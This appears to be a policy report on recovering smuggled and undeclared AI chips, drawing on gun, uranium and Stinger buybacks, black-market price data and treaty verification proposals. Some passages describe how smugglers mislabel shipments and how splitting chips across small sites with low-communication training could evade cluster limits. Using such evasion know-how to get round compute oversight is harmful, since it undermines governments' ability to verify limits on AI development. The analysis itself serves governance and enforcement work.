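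A much larger purchase followed under a 20-year agreement, in which Russia diluted 500 tonnes of uranium from dismantled warheads and American power companies bought it as fuel. The deal had no net cost to American taxpayers because the uranium had a safe civilian use and customers. Recovered chips have a similar resale market.

Many research reactors ran on highly enriched uranium supplied by the United States or the Soviet Union, and their operators needed another fuel to keep them running. From 1978, American scientists developed low-enriched fuels for these reactors that are unsuitable for bombs. In 1996 the United States began a large programme to take back spent fuel of American origin, charging rich countries a fee and covering the costs of poorer ones. A parallel programme with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had returned about two tonnes of Soviet-supplied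 highly enriched uranium by the mid-2010s.

Some operators wanted something other than replacement fuel. In 2002, the Vinča institute near Belgrade gave up 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in an operation that depended on a promise to help with its decaying spent fuel. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, pledged $5 million for the clean-up because the US government couldn't pay for that kind of work. For a university with undeclared chips, the equivalent might be free time on a monitored cloud service.

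These programmes removed material that inspectors could weigh and test. Nobody can measure how many bombs or thefts they prevented.

### The CIA and the Stinger missiles

In the 1980s, the CIA gave Afghan fighters Stingers, which are shoulder-fired, heat-seeking anti-aircraft missiles. After the Soviet withdrawal in 1989, the agency wanted the unused ones back before terrorists or hostile governments bought them. It had no legal power over the holders, who included warlords and arms dealers, so it could only offer them money.

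According to Slate, the CIA set aside $65 million for a programme, begun in 1993, to buy back missiles supplied to Afghan fighters. That was about twice what the missiles had originally cost. The CIA paid at least $100,000 for each missile and possibly as much as $200,000. At those prices, the budget would have bought between 325 and 650 missiles. Slate says 1,000 were originally supplied, but Afghan commanders spoke of several thousand, so the share recovered is unknown. A former intelligence officer called the programme an abysmal failure. The website Rare Historical Photos says the government recovered most of the missiles, but it is a much weaker source.

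According to Slate, the most immediate effect of the CIA's buyback was to raise the black-market price of Stingers. *As Afghan War Funding Dries Up, Weapons Flood Pakistani Market*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that dealers on the Pakistani border had quoted about $80,000 a missile in early 1992. If that was the going rate, the CIA offered 25% to 150% more. Alan Kuperman, a political scientist who has studied the Stingers, told Slate that sellers could use the money to buy cheaper anti-aircraft missiles and other weapons.

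The evidence on prices is thin because it comes from dealers and unnamed officials. Dawn's *26 stingers retrieved 200 still missing* gives a lower American price for the early 1990s, $65,000 including the middleman's commission. It reports that the United States resumed buying at $120,000 a missile after September 2001, when more than 200 were still missing. Many probably no longer worked by then, since their batteries degrade with age, as an analyst told RFE/RL.

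### How the precedents compare with AI chips

The table compares the items on the five points that matter most for a buyback.

| Item | Holders | Does it earn income? | Useful life | Can the holder replace it? | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns banned in Australia and New Zealand | Hundreds of thousands in Australia, fewer in New Zealand | Rarely, except for farmers, pest controllers and dealers | Decades | Not legally, except for a few permitted uses | Partial |
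| Guns in American cities | Millions | Rarely | Decades | Easily, at a gun shop | Usually none |
| Kazakhstan's uranium | One plant | No | Practically unlimited | No | Soviet records, badly wrong |
| Research-reactor fuel | Reactor operators in dozens of countries | Indirectly, by running the reactor | Years in use | Yes, often with safer fuel | National and IAEA records |
| Stingers | Unknown number of warlords and dealers | Only when sold | Limited by the battery | Yes, with other missiles | None that was reliable |
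| Diverted chips in China | Perhaps 100 to 1,500 | Yes | About five or six years | Yes, with smuggled or Chinese chips | None, though manufacturers have serial numbers |

Dividing Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips by the size of a typical documented order gives a rough number of chip holders. There would be about 93 if each had 5,000 chips, and about 1,550 if each had 300. Officials could negotiate individually with that many holders, which Australia could never have done with its gun owners, but they would first have to find them.

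Chips are harder to buy back than any of the weapons because their owners can earn income from them. At $2 an hour, an H100 rented out around the clock brings in about $17,500 a year before electricity and other costs, more than half the price of a new one. Unlike a hunter who sells his rifle, a cloud company that sells its chips may also lose its customers, and would want compensation for that as well as for the chips. Australia faced a smaller version of this problem when 480 gun dealers claimed for lost business.

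The speed of replacement is an even bigger difference. Ferrazares and colleagues cite an estimate that Australia, which had no gun manufacturers, imported only about 30,000 guns a year. At that rate, replacing the 640,000 guns it collected would have taken 21 years. Most owners also could no longer legally buy the banned types. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that smugglers brought roughly 300,000 chips into China in 2025. If a buyback matched Australia's 43% and recovered 200,000 chips, smugglers would replace them in eight months at that rate.

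The Stinger programme is the closest precedent for buying back chips in China. The United States would again be bidding for goods outside its jurisdiction, with no list of holders, against buyers who could pay well. The CIA's experience suggests that a generous offer can raise the price of whatever remains. Because a single Stinger can bring down an airliner, 200 missing missiles were a serious danger, but 200 missing H100s would add very little to China's computing capacity. A chip buyback could therefore miss many small holders and still be useful if it reached the large ones. However, a chip in a data centre earns money for its holder every month, unlike a Stinger in storage, so the holder has more reason to refuse an offer.

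New Zealand is a better guide to what a government could do at home if it required owners to declare their chips. It had police powers, a clear ban and, for some guns, a list of owners. Manufacturers' sales records could provide a similar list for chips, although it would have gaps where chips were sold through resellers. New Zealand let owners keep a banned gun unmodified only if the police approved a specific purpose, such as pest control or collecting. If a government instead let anyone keep declared chips, holders could choose between selling and registering them, and most lawful businesses would probably register.

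## Do penalties and raids push chips into black markets?

Export restrictions have created an illegal trade in Nvidia chips. Enforcement has probably raised black-market prices, but seizures and prison sentences seem to explain only a small part of the rise. There is almost no evidence so far that enforcement has made holders split their chips into smaller, better hidden clusters.

Each of these claims needs different evidence. Researchers can test whether a restriction creates an illegal market by comparing the trade before and after a rule change. They have to separate the effect of enforcement from other causes of scarcity to show that it raises prices. They would need records of how many chips each holder has over time to show that enforcement scatters chips, and nobody appears to have published such records.

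### The trade in China

Selling a restricted chip is legal inside China. GamersNexus, which interviewed middlemen, users and repairers, calls the trade there "just a market". A vendor in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district, told The Washington Post that Russians and Iranians had been buying from him for four or five years (Shalev, 2026, *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen*).

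The chips enter this trade through ordinary sales channels. Avellar and Grunewald describe how a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, supply many more small resellers around the world. Arpu's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips* reports that data centre operators and authorised Nvidia customers have also resold some of their servers to China.

Inside China, brokers connect these suppliers with buyers. Epoch AI estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through brokers, while users arrange the rest themselves. One vendor told The New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The Financial Times found that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips between April and July 2025, and one reseller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of that.

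Shenzhen's independent repair shops make the chips easier to sell, because buyers don't have to rely on Nvidia for support. Some Chinese firms may also build their own servers from smuggled parts. Grunewald and Fist found retailers advertising Chinese builders' machines with banned Nvidia chips inside, which suggests smugglers bring in loose cards and modules as well as finished servers.

### Did the restrictions create the illegal market?

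Before October 2022, a Chinese company could order Nvidia's best chips from a distributor, so it had no reason to smuggle them. In 2023, journalists found small illegal deals, mostly for tens of A100s. Reuters' *China’s military and government buy Nvidia chips despite US ban* (2024) used tender documents to show that military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small batches from largely unknown suppliers.

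In October 2023, BIS banned the A800 and H800, slower models that Nvidia had made for China. By 2024, brokers were selling hundreds or thousands of chips at a time. In mid-2025, Grunewald and Fist estimated that the best banned chip had about seven times the training performance of the best one that Chinese companies could legally import, and two to three times that of the best Chinese chip.

Removing a restriction should therefore shrink the illegal market. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. According to Epoch AI, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall at first, but China then limited H20 imports itself, and it isn't clear whether smuggling recovered. The episode supports the claim that removing restrictions reduces smuggling, but it was too short to show how much a permanent change would prevent.

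The H200 is an even weaker test, because few of the chips arrived after Washington allowed their sale in January 2026. According to the newsletter AI Central, the US Commerce Secretary confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China by April. In September, Fadilpasic (2026) reported in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* that Nvidia had sent AI chips to China under tightly controlled terms. Dealers' prices for the more powerful B300, which remained banned, more than doubled in the first half of the year. Beijing's import limits probably helped sustain the illegal market, since they also blocked a lawful alternative.

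The restrictions created the illegal market, but they may still have worked, because the illegal trade can be much smaller than the legal trade it replaced. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 outnumber all the chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025.

### Prices since 2024

In 2024, smuggled chips were "not substantially more expensive" than legal ones in the United States, according to Grunewald and Fist. Renting Nvidia's high-end chips could even cost less in China than in America, according to a Financial Times report summarised in GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*.

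Markups varied widely between deals. In two cases for which Epoch AI lists both prices, one broker resold about $180 million worth of H100s for $230 million, a markup of 28%, and another resold $50 million worth of chips for $103 million, a markup of 106%.

The large increase in prices came in 2026. The table shows the prices that journalists and dealers reported for eight-chip servers. The earliest figure comes from Semafor's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. The TechNews figures are converted at seven yuan to the dollar.

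| Date | Server | Price in China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Eight high-end Nvidia chips | About $300,000 | Semafor |
| Early 2025 | Blackwell | Over $600,000 | Arpu |
| About December 2025 | B300 | 4 million yuan, or $570,000 | TechNews |
| June 2026 | B300 | Over 8 million yuan, or $1.1 million | TechNews |
| Late September 2026 | B300 | $2 million | Shalev |
| Early November 2026 | B300 | $2.8 million | Downing |
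| Late November 2026 | B300 | $3 million to $3.4 million | Shalev |

The same B300 server sold for $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States in November, so a worldwide shortage can't explain most of the difference. Some of these figures are asking prices, so buyers may have paid less.

Old chips became more expensive too. The price of servers with A100s, a model about five years old, tripled to as much as $82,000, according to James (2026) (*China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). Anyone in China who already owned such a server therefore gained from the shortage.

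### How risk adds to the price

*Risks and Prices* (1986), by Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman, explains how enforcement raises the price of illegal drugs. Dealers may lose their goods, go to prison or suffer violence, and they stay in the business only if the price compensates them for those risks. Enforcement that increases the risks therefore raises the price, as a tax would.

For chips, the price that just covers a smuggler's hardware and risks is:

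*P* = *C*/(1 − *s*) + *R*/*n*

Here *C* is the cost of a chip, *s* is the share of chips lost in transit, *R* is the yearly payment that would compensate everyone involved for the risk of prison, and *n* is the number of chips delivered in a year. Shipping, bribes and ordinary profit would be extra.

If a chip costs $30,000 and officers seize 10% of shipments, the smuggler has to buy ten chips to deliver nine, so each delivered chip costs $33,333. If they seize 20%, it costs $37,500.

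Suppose ten people in a smuggling operation each face a 5% yearly chance of a five-year sentence and want $200,000 for each expected year in prison. Together they would need $500,000 a year to accept the risk. That adds $500 to the price of each chip if they deliver 1,000 a year, but $10,000 if they deliver only 50. The threat of prison therefore favours large operations, unless investigators are much more likely to catch them than small ones.

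Real couriers have accepted far less. Semafor describes a Chinese student who carried six Nvidia chips through Singapore customs for $600. If he would need $100,000 to accept a year in prison, that fee would compensate him for only a 0.6% chance of serving one, so he probably thought he was in almost no danger.

### What raised prices in 2026?

According to the model, the seizures that American officers have announced explain little of the prices in Shenzhen. If a server costs $550,000 in America and sells for $3.2 million in China, officers would have to seize about 83% of shipments for losses alone to account for the difference. The announced seizures come to roughly 1% of the estimated trade, and losing 1% would add less than $6,000 to the price of a server.

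The risk of prison doesn't fully explain the price difference either. The difference is about $2.65 million a server, so a group of ten that delivered 100 servers would receive $265 million above the cost of the hardware. Even if each member wanted $10 million a year for the risk, that would explain less than half of the difference.

Scarcity is a better explanation. When smugglers can't quickly find more servers, the few available ones go to the buyers who will pay most. James links the June 2026 increase to a crackdown on smuggling and a freeze at customs, both of which reduced supply. Later that year, Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Stan. Sellers can also reduce supply without any seizures by refusing suspicious orders.

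The export rule that BIS announced on 16 November may have added to the price increase but didn't start it. If the reports describe similar systems, about two-thirds of the rise since September came before the announcement. Prices also rose even though, according to Shalev, the Commerce Department had moved some export-control agents onto the Commerce Secretary's security detail.

Enforcement in the broad sense, including licence rules and sellers' own checks, has therefore probably raised prices. The evidence that raids and prison sentences did so is much weaker. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare prices for the same server model just before and after individual arrests.

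### How far do the lessons from drugs apply?

Research on drugs gives some reason for caution about tougher sentences. The number of people in American prisons for drug offences rose fifteenfold between 1980 and 2000. In *An Empirical Analysis of Imprisoning Drug Offenders* (2004), Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt estimated that harsher punishment had raised cocaine prices by only 5% to 15%.

Cutting off supply can have a larger effect, but it may not last. In 1995, American authorities shut down two companies that supplied ingredients for methamphetamine. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found in *The War on Drugs* (2009) that the drug's price tripled and then returned to its earlier level within four months. A chip shortage could last longer, because Nvidia controls the supply of its chips and smugglers can't switch to another factory.

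Seizures also affect the two trades differently. Most of the street price of cocaine comes from the costs and risks of distributing it after import, so smugglers can cheaply replace what they lose at the border. In 2024, by contrast, the hardware made up most of what a Chinese buyer paid for a smuggled chip, so a seizure destroyed most of the value of the sale. Smugglers have less to fear from losing a shipment as the price in China rises. At November 2026 prices, the hardware costs about a sixth of the sale price, and the margin on one delivered server could pay for nearly five seized ones.

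High margins also give smugglers more money to spend on avoiding detection. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers could already spend more than 15 times as much as BIS could on enforcing the chip controls. BIS's whole export enforcement budget was $55 million in 2024, equal to the margin on about 21 servers at the latest Shenzhen prices.

The comparison with drugs is weaker after a sale, because a drug user has to keep buying while a company can use a chip for years. Interrupting supply therefore hurts new buyers most, and existing holders keep their computing capacity. But chips need electricity, cooling, spare parts and software, which gives investigators more ways to find them or make them less useful. This matters most in countries where the authorities are looking for the chips, whereas a data centre in China can buy electricity and repairs openly.

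Companies also use chips to earn income. A company that pays $3.2 million for a B300 server and runs it constantly for five years has to earn about $9.10 per chip per hour to recover the purchase price, before electricity and other costs. At the American price of $550,000, it needs less than $1.60. A company with valuable work for the chips may accept the higher cost, but most others will look for an alternative.

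### How do buyers respond to higher prices?

Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. In the earlier example, doubling the share of seized chips from 10% to 20% raised the price by 12.5%. That increase would reduce sales by about 6% if the elasticity is −0.5 and by about 21% if it is −2.

The elasticity also determines whether enforcement raises total spending on smuggled chips. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006), by Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman, makes the point that when demand responds weakly to price, buyers spend more in total as the price rises. The same price increase would raise total spending by about 6% with an elasticity of −0.5, but lower it by about 11% with an elasticity of −2.

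Nobody appears to have estimated the elasticity of demand for smuggled chips, and it probably differs between buyers. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, said in 2024 that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Such a company may keep buying after a large price increase. Other buyers can't afford to, and James reports that some have turned to older chips or gaming cards.

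Higher prices would therefore push universities and small start-ups out of the market before well-funded companies and military laboratories. Total computing capacity would fall, but the buyers that most worry American officials might keep nearly all of theirs.

### What do buyers use instead?

Renting chips abroad used to be the easiest alternative to buying smuggled ones, and it should limit what companies will pay for them. Renting became harder in 2026. Downing reports that Nvidia imposed a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers on partners that rent out its chips overseas, and BIS then began requiring licences for large rentals. B300 rental prices then fell, Stan reported, while prices in Shenzhen rose, so restricting rentals may have made smuggled chips more attractive. But leaving rentals unrestricted would let the same companies use the same chips without smuggling them.

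Licensed H200s would also compete with smuggled chips if both governments allowed their sale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term, and that the policy doesn't appear to be changing China's push to replace American technology. Legal sales can shrink the black market while increasing the computing capacity that the controls were meant to limit.

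Chinese chips are becoming a more serious alternative. Among 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025, Grunewald and Fist found only two that were trained on Chinese chips. Production has grown since then. AI Central reports that Huawei began mass production of its Ascend 950PR in April 2026 and aimed to make 750,000 by the end of the year. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, projects that in 2026 China's older chipmaking machines will be able to print millions of high-end logic dies, the pieces of silicon that Huawei packages into AI chips.

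Chinese companies can switch to domestic chips more easily for running finished models than for training new ones. Chinese officials have told AI laboratories to use domestic chips for running models, while considering H200s for advanced research, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. A company that replaces smuggled Nvidia chips with Huawei's may lose some performance, but it also moves its work onto hardware that Nvidia can't trace and BIS can't keep out of China.

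### Has enforcement scattered the chips?

Smugglers hide chips from the authorities while moving them. They have labelled shipments as tea or toys, changed routes and shown dummy servers to inspectors. But the available evidence doesn't show that their customers keep chips in smaller clusters as a result.

Reported deals grew in size from tens of chips in 2023 to thousands in 2024, even as the US government tightened its rules. Part of the reason may be that a front company costs a few thousand dollars to set up however many servers it orders, so the setup cost per server is lower in larger deals. Journalists may also be more likely to hear about large deals. A buyer who places a big order may not keep all the chips together, and Epoch AI can't tell whether the number of vendors in China rose or fell in 2025.

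Most holders in China have little reason to scatter their chips, because their government isn't looking for them. The incentive would be much stronger in a country that searched for undeclared clusters above a certain size. A holder there could divide 160 H100s among ten buildings to stay within a limit of 16 per site. The government's level of concern would depend partly on what the separated chips could still do.

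### Can scattered chips still train a model?

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, tested this possibility with a computer simulation. Rahman assumed that a developer kept each site at or below the capacity of 16 H100s and linked the sites over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the connections inside modern data centres.

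The simulated developer uses DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. The sites then send each other compressed summaries of what changed, average them, and continue from the result. This takes much less bandwidth than sharing updates after every step, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the computing. Rahman multiplies the losses from infrequent exchanges, compression and differences between copies to estimate the whole network's efficiency.

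The table shows the cheapest arrangement that Rahman found for each of several amounts of training computation, measured in arithmetic operations. The efficiency figures compare the scattered chips with the same chips in one cluster.

| Training computation | Sites | Chips at each site | Hardware cost | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 2 | 16 H100s | $1.6 million | 80% |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 16 GH200s | $31 million | 37% |
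| 2.1 × 10²⁵, as for GPT-4 | 101 | 16 GH200s | $91 million | 26% |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵, as for Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 50 A100s | $441 million | 15% |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 16 H100s | $3.8 billion | 39% |

The GH200 has about the same computing capacity as an H100 but more memory. Efficiency rises again in the last row because each pair of sites shares one copy of the model, so fewer copies can diverge.

Scattered chips would therefore still be useful, but a developer would need many more of them. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations costs about three times as much on scattered chips as on chips in one place. Matching the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would take about 1,600 chips, fewer than the 2,400 H100s in one reported smuggling order. Algorithms have improved since 2023, so the same computation could now produce a better model.

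The resulting model would still be worse than one trained with the same computation in a single cluster, because each site's limited memory forces the developer to train a smaller model on more data than is ideal. Rahman estimates that the GPT-4-sized run would only match a well-planned run of 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over a third of the computation it actually used.

These figures are uncertain at large scales. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The largest real training run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, less than a fortieth of the GPT-4 figure. It performed better than the simulation assumed in some respects. But Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough high-quality data and can keep the operation secret for up to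 two years.

A size limit based only on computing speed would also leave a loophole. A site with 50 A100s has slightly less computing speed than one with 16 H100s but more than three times the memory, so it can hold a larger model. Rahman recommends a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory per site. That would force a developer to use about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality, and raise the cost of a 10²⁵-operation run by roughly 50%.

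Using more sites involves more purchases, landlords and technicians, so more people could inform the authorities. But a raid on one building might not stop the training, because newer methods of training across several sites can continue after losing some of them. Officers would have to identify much of the network and search many places at once. Scattering the chips would be a smaller problem for someone who only wanted to run a finished model, since a single server can often do that without communicating with other servers.

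## How would a treaty bring undeclared chips under control?

A treaty limiting AI development could make a chip illegal to keep even if nobody had smuggled it. Suppose a university in Ohio bought 64 H100s from an authorised dealer in 2024. It has broken no export rule and doesn't have to tell anyone it owns them. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the American government would have 120 days to locate those chips and bring them under monitoring, and the university would be legally required to disclose them.

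Under a treaty, recovery would reach many more owners than it does now. Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips is about 2% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips it counts worldwide. Governments would also have better tools for finding domestic chips. They could order owners to report their clusters, compare the reports with dealers' sales records, and interview the technicians who build data centres.

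A treaty would remove the main obstacle to recovering diverted chips in China by requiring the authorities there to look for them, which they currently have no reason to do.

No such treaty is close. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that worries about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between President Trump and President Xi. In November the two leaders agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military AI decisions, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Neither government has explained how it will carry out that agreement.

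### From declaration to inspection

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict by current standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The rules on chips are meant to let each country check that the others are respecting these limits.

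The draft applies to "covered chip clusters", meaning sets of interconnected chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. Three ordinary eight-chip servers wired together would qualify, as would a single Vera Rubin rack. Each country would have 120 days to locate its clusters and consolidate them in declared facilities. A large data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned. MIRI expects governments could find the largest sites within days or weeks, but moving smaller clusters could take longer because space may have to be built for them.

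Countries would update their chip registers every 90 days, which is long enough for a serious violation. At the training speed MIRI assumes, about 130 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in that time. Registers therefore have to be combined with closer supervision. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Remote monitoring might later replace some visits, but MIRI thinks suitable security features are still two to five years away.

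Owners could destroy chips only under supervision. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed many of its banned weapons without United Nations inspectors present, and then spent years unable to prove how many it had destroyed. A country that crushed 10,000 undeclared chips on its own would have the same difficulty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also call for verified decommissioning, along with tougher penalties for diverting chips. Their proposal doesn't depend on a treaty, so a government could adopt both measures now.

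If one country suspected another of hiding a cluster, it could demand a challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention has given its members a similar right since 1997, but none had used it by 2025. Accusing another government strains relations, and an inspection that finds nothing makes the next accusation harder. The right may still discourage cheating, though it's hard to tell how much.

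The draft also provides for sting operations, in which officers pose as buyers or sellers of undeclared chips. Stings are suited to small clusters, because satellites can't pick them out but their owners still need a supplier. Stings would also make dealers wary of new customers. Entrapment is a defence in the United States, so prosecutors there would have to show that a defendant was already willing to commit the crime.

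### Why the line is at 16 chips

The time needed for a training run is:

*t* = *C*/(*nru*)

Here *C* is the number of operations in the run, *n* is the number of chips, *r* is each chip's peak speed, and *u* is the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice. MIRI assumes a *u* of 50% and 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen H100s would then take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. With 16-bit arithmetic, which halves the chip's speed, both times would double.

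The table extends the calculation to larger holdings. It assumes that efficiency stays at 50%, so the times for the biggest clusters are optimistic.

| Undeclared H100s | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 130 | 22 hours | 90 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 500,000 | 20 seconds | 34 minutes |

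Someone with 16 undeclared chips could therefore do training that should have been monitored, but training that the treaty bans would be impractical. MIRI considers the smaller runs acceptable as long as governments also restrict research into better algorithms. The limit would affect very few private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A lower limit would also be much harder to enforce.

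Governments would still have to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in case someone assembled a cluster from loose chips. MIRI doesn't propose registering every chip, because it expects few loose ones to be unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the clusters.

Rahman's simulation, in which a developer links many small sites over the internet, shows a weakness in this reasoning. Such a network would probably count as one cluster, since the definition covers interconnected chips. But an inspector who visited one site would find at most 16 H100s and nothing obviously illegal.

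Better algorithms would weaken the limit even without such networks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and a single H100 after about two and a half. Sudden advances are also possible: the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold, and a similar advance would require an immediate cut from 16 chips to two.

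The treaty's technical body could lower the limit, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents at first. But if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues think governments should restrict the research rather than monitor those computers. The 16-chip limit therefore depends on a research ban that may be harder to enforce than the limit.

### Plan A and the missing 1.5%

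*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, sets out a different plan. It is a year-by-year scenario of a policy the group calls Plan A, which it presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Unlike MIRI, the group would let companies keep developing more capable AI, slowly and in public view.

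The two governments would first take joint control of new chips by requiring chipmakers to supply only licensed customers. They would trace existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The chips would then go into licensed data centres where each side could send auditors, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text but writes there in his own name. Owners would also have to register their chips, accept inspections and get permission to resell, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

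The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Using only public sources, Epoch AI linked 78% to an owner. Governments could trace many more by compelling companies to open their records, but nobody has tested whether they could reach 98.5%. Alexander describes a search that relies on sales records and the visibility of large data centres, and doesn't mention payments to holders, penalties or raids. Those would matter most for chips missing from the records.

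Plan A can tolerate some missing chips because official projects would have so many more. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The group calculates that a project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

By MIRI's standard, 500,000 hidden chips would be a disaster, since they could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about half an hour. MIRI wants nobody to train a model above a fixed size, so it focuses on the absolute number of hidden chips. The AI Futures Project cares more about hidden chips' share of the total, because it wants any hidden project to stay far behind the official ones.

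That share protects against a covert project only if the project can't catch up by other means. Plan A would make AI research public, which would also help anyone with hidden chips. Partly for that reason, the AI Futures Project wants progress to come mainly from adding monitored chips, which a covert project couldn't easily match. A long official pause would also give a covert project time to catch up.

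### One deadline or several

MIRI's draft sets one deadline, but its commentary considers earlier deadlines for the largest sites. For example, data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents might have 10 days, and those above 10,000 another 30. Intelligence agencies could check the first declarations almost immediately and improve their methods before they had to look for smaller clusters. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty similarly left out underground nuclear tests, which were difficult to detect.

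The disadvantage is that owners of smaller clusters would have more time to hide them. Someone with 5,000 H100s would have at least 40 days before a declaration was due. In that time, the owner could use the chips for about 17 runs of 10²⁴ operations each, or move them into rented rooms around the country. A company with 12,000 chips might also divide them between two buildings to qualify for the later date.

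The Chemical Weapons Convention avoided much of this problem by setting separate deadlines for declaration and destruction. Members had to declare their stockpiles within 30 days of joining, and the original members then had ten years to destroy them in stages. A chip treaty could require every owner to submit a list of serial numbers by one early date, then move the chips in an order based on the size of each owner's holdings. Owners couldn't sell or move any chips until inspectors arrived. Compiling a list takes much less time than building a data centre, so even a small university could probably meet the first deadline.

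To prevent owners from splitting their clusters, the treaty could base each owner's place in the queue on the chips it held before the negotiations became public. Sales records would help officials check this, but they would be least useful for chips that had passed through several resellers.

### Amnesty, payment, penalties and raids

Amnesty and payment should normally come before penalties and raids. Most owners would have bought their chips lawfully, so they would need clear notice and a place to put the chips more than they would need amnesty. Holders of smuggled chips would also need a promise of immunity. If police raided owners before the amnesty ended, others might stop trusting that promise.

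Starting with a few raids could raise the price that holders will accept in a buyback. A greater fear of getting caught lowers that price, but raids may also make holders more afraid of being punished after they return their chips. In the buyback example of a $30,000 H100 and a $100,000 penalty, holders would accept $1,300 less if a raid raised the chance of getting caught by one percentage point. But if it also raised the perceived chance of punishment after a return by two points, they would want $2,000 more, so the price would rise by $700.

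The treaty would itself make hidden chips less valuable, since their holders couldn't openly rent them out, repair them or sell them. If an H100's value fell from $30,000 to $20,000, a holder with a 10% chance of getting caught would accept $8,000 for it instead of $17,000. Buyback payments could therefore be lower than without a treaty, and they should end at the deadline.

Raids would be easier to target after the deadline. Officials could compare the declarations with dealers' records and look first at buyers who had declared nothing. Some of them would have resold their chips honestly, so officials could often resolve these cases with a letter or a request for the resale contract. Stings would also be most appropriate at this stage, when every holder had already had a chance to declare.

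An amnesty should have an exception for anyone using undeclared chips for a banned training run. With 10,000 H100s, such a run could finish in little more than a day, so waiting for the amnesty to expire would defeat the purpose of the treaty. The police could seize those chips at once and let a court decide later whether the owner qualified for immunity.

### Chips that a government hides

Penalties and raids don't work if the state itself holds the chips. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject any system that relies on countries submitting chips voluntarily.

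Scher and colleagues would have each side use its own intelligence agencies to investigate the other, alongside the official inspections. They also think that large secret government data centres probably don't exist yet, which is an argument for making an agreement before anyone builds them.

These replies are more convincing for the largest sites than for medium-sized ones, which might escape a search. Monitoring researchers could be more effective than monitoring buildings. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for advanced AI research. Inspectors could interview many of them, and anyone running a secret project would have to explain where its researchers had gone.

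Another objection is that old chips soon won't matter. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, today's chips would make up about 30% of the total after one year and 3% after three. Scher and colleagues reply that hidden chips are dangerous because of their absolute number, since 10,000 H100s can do just as much computing however many new chips others install. This reply is persuasive for a treaty that bans training above a fixed size, but less so for Plan A, where official projects keep growing.

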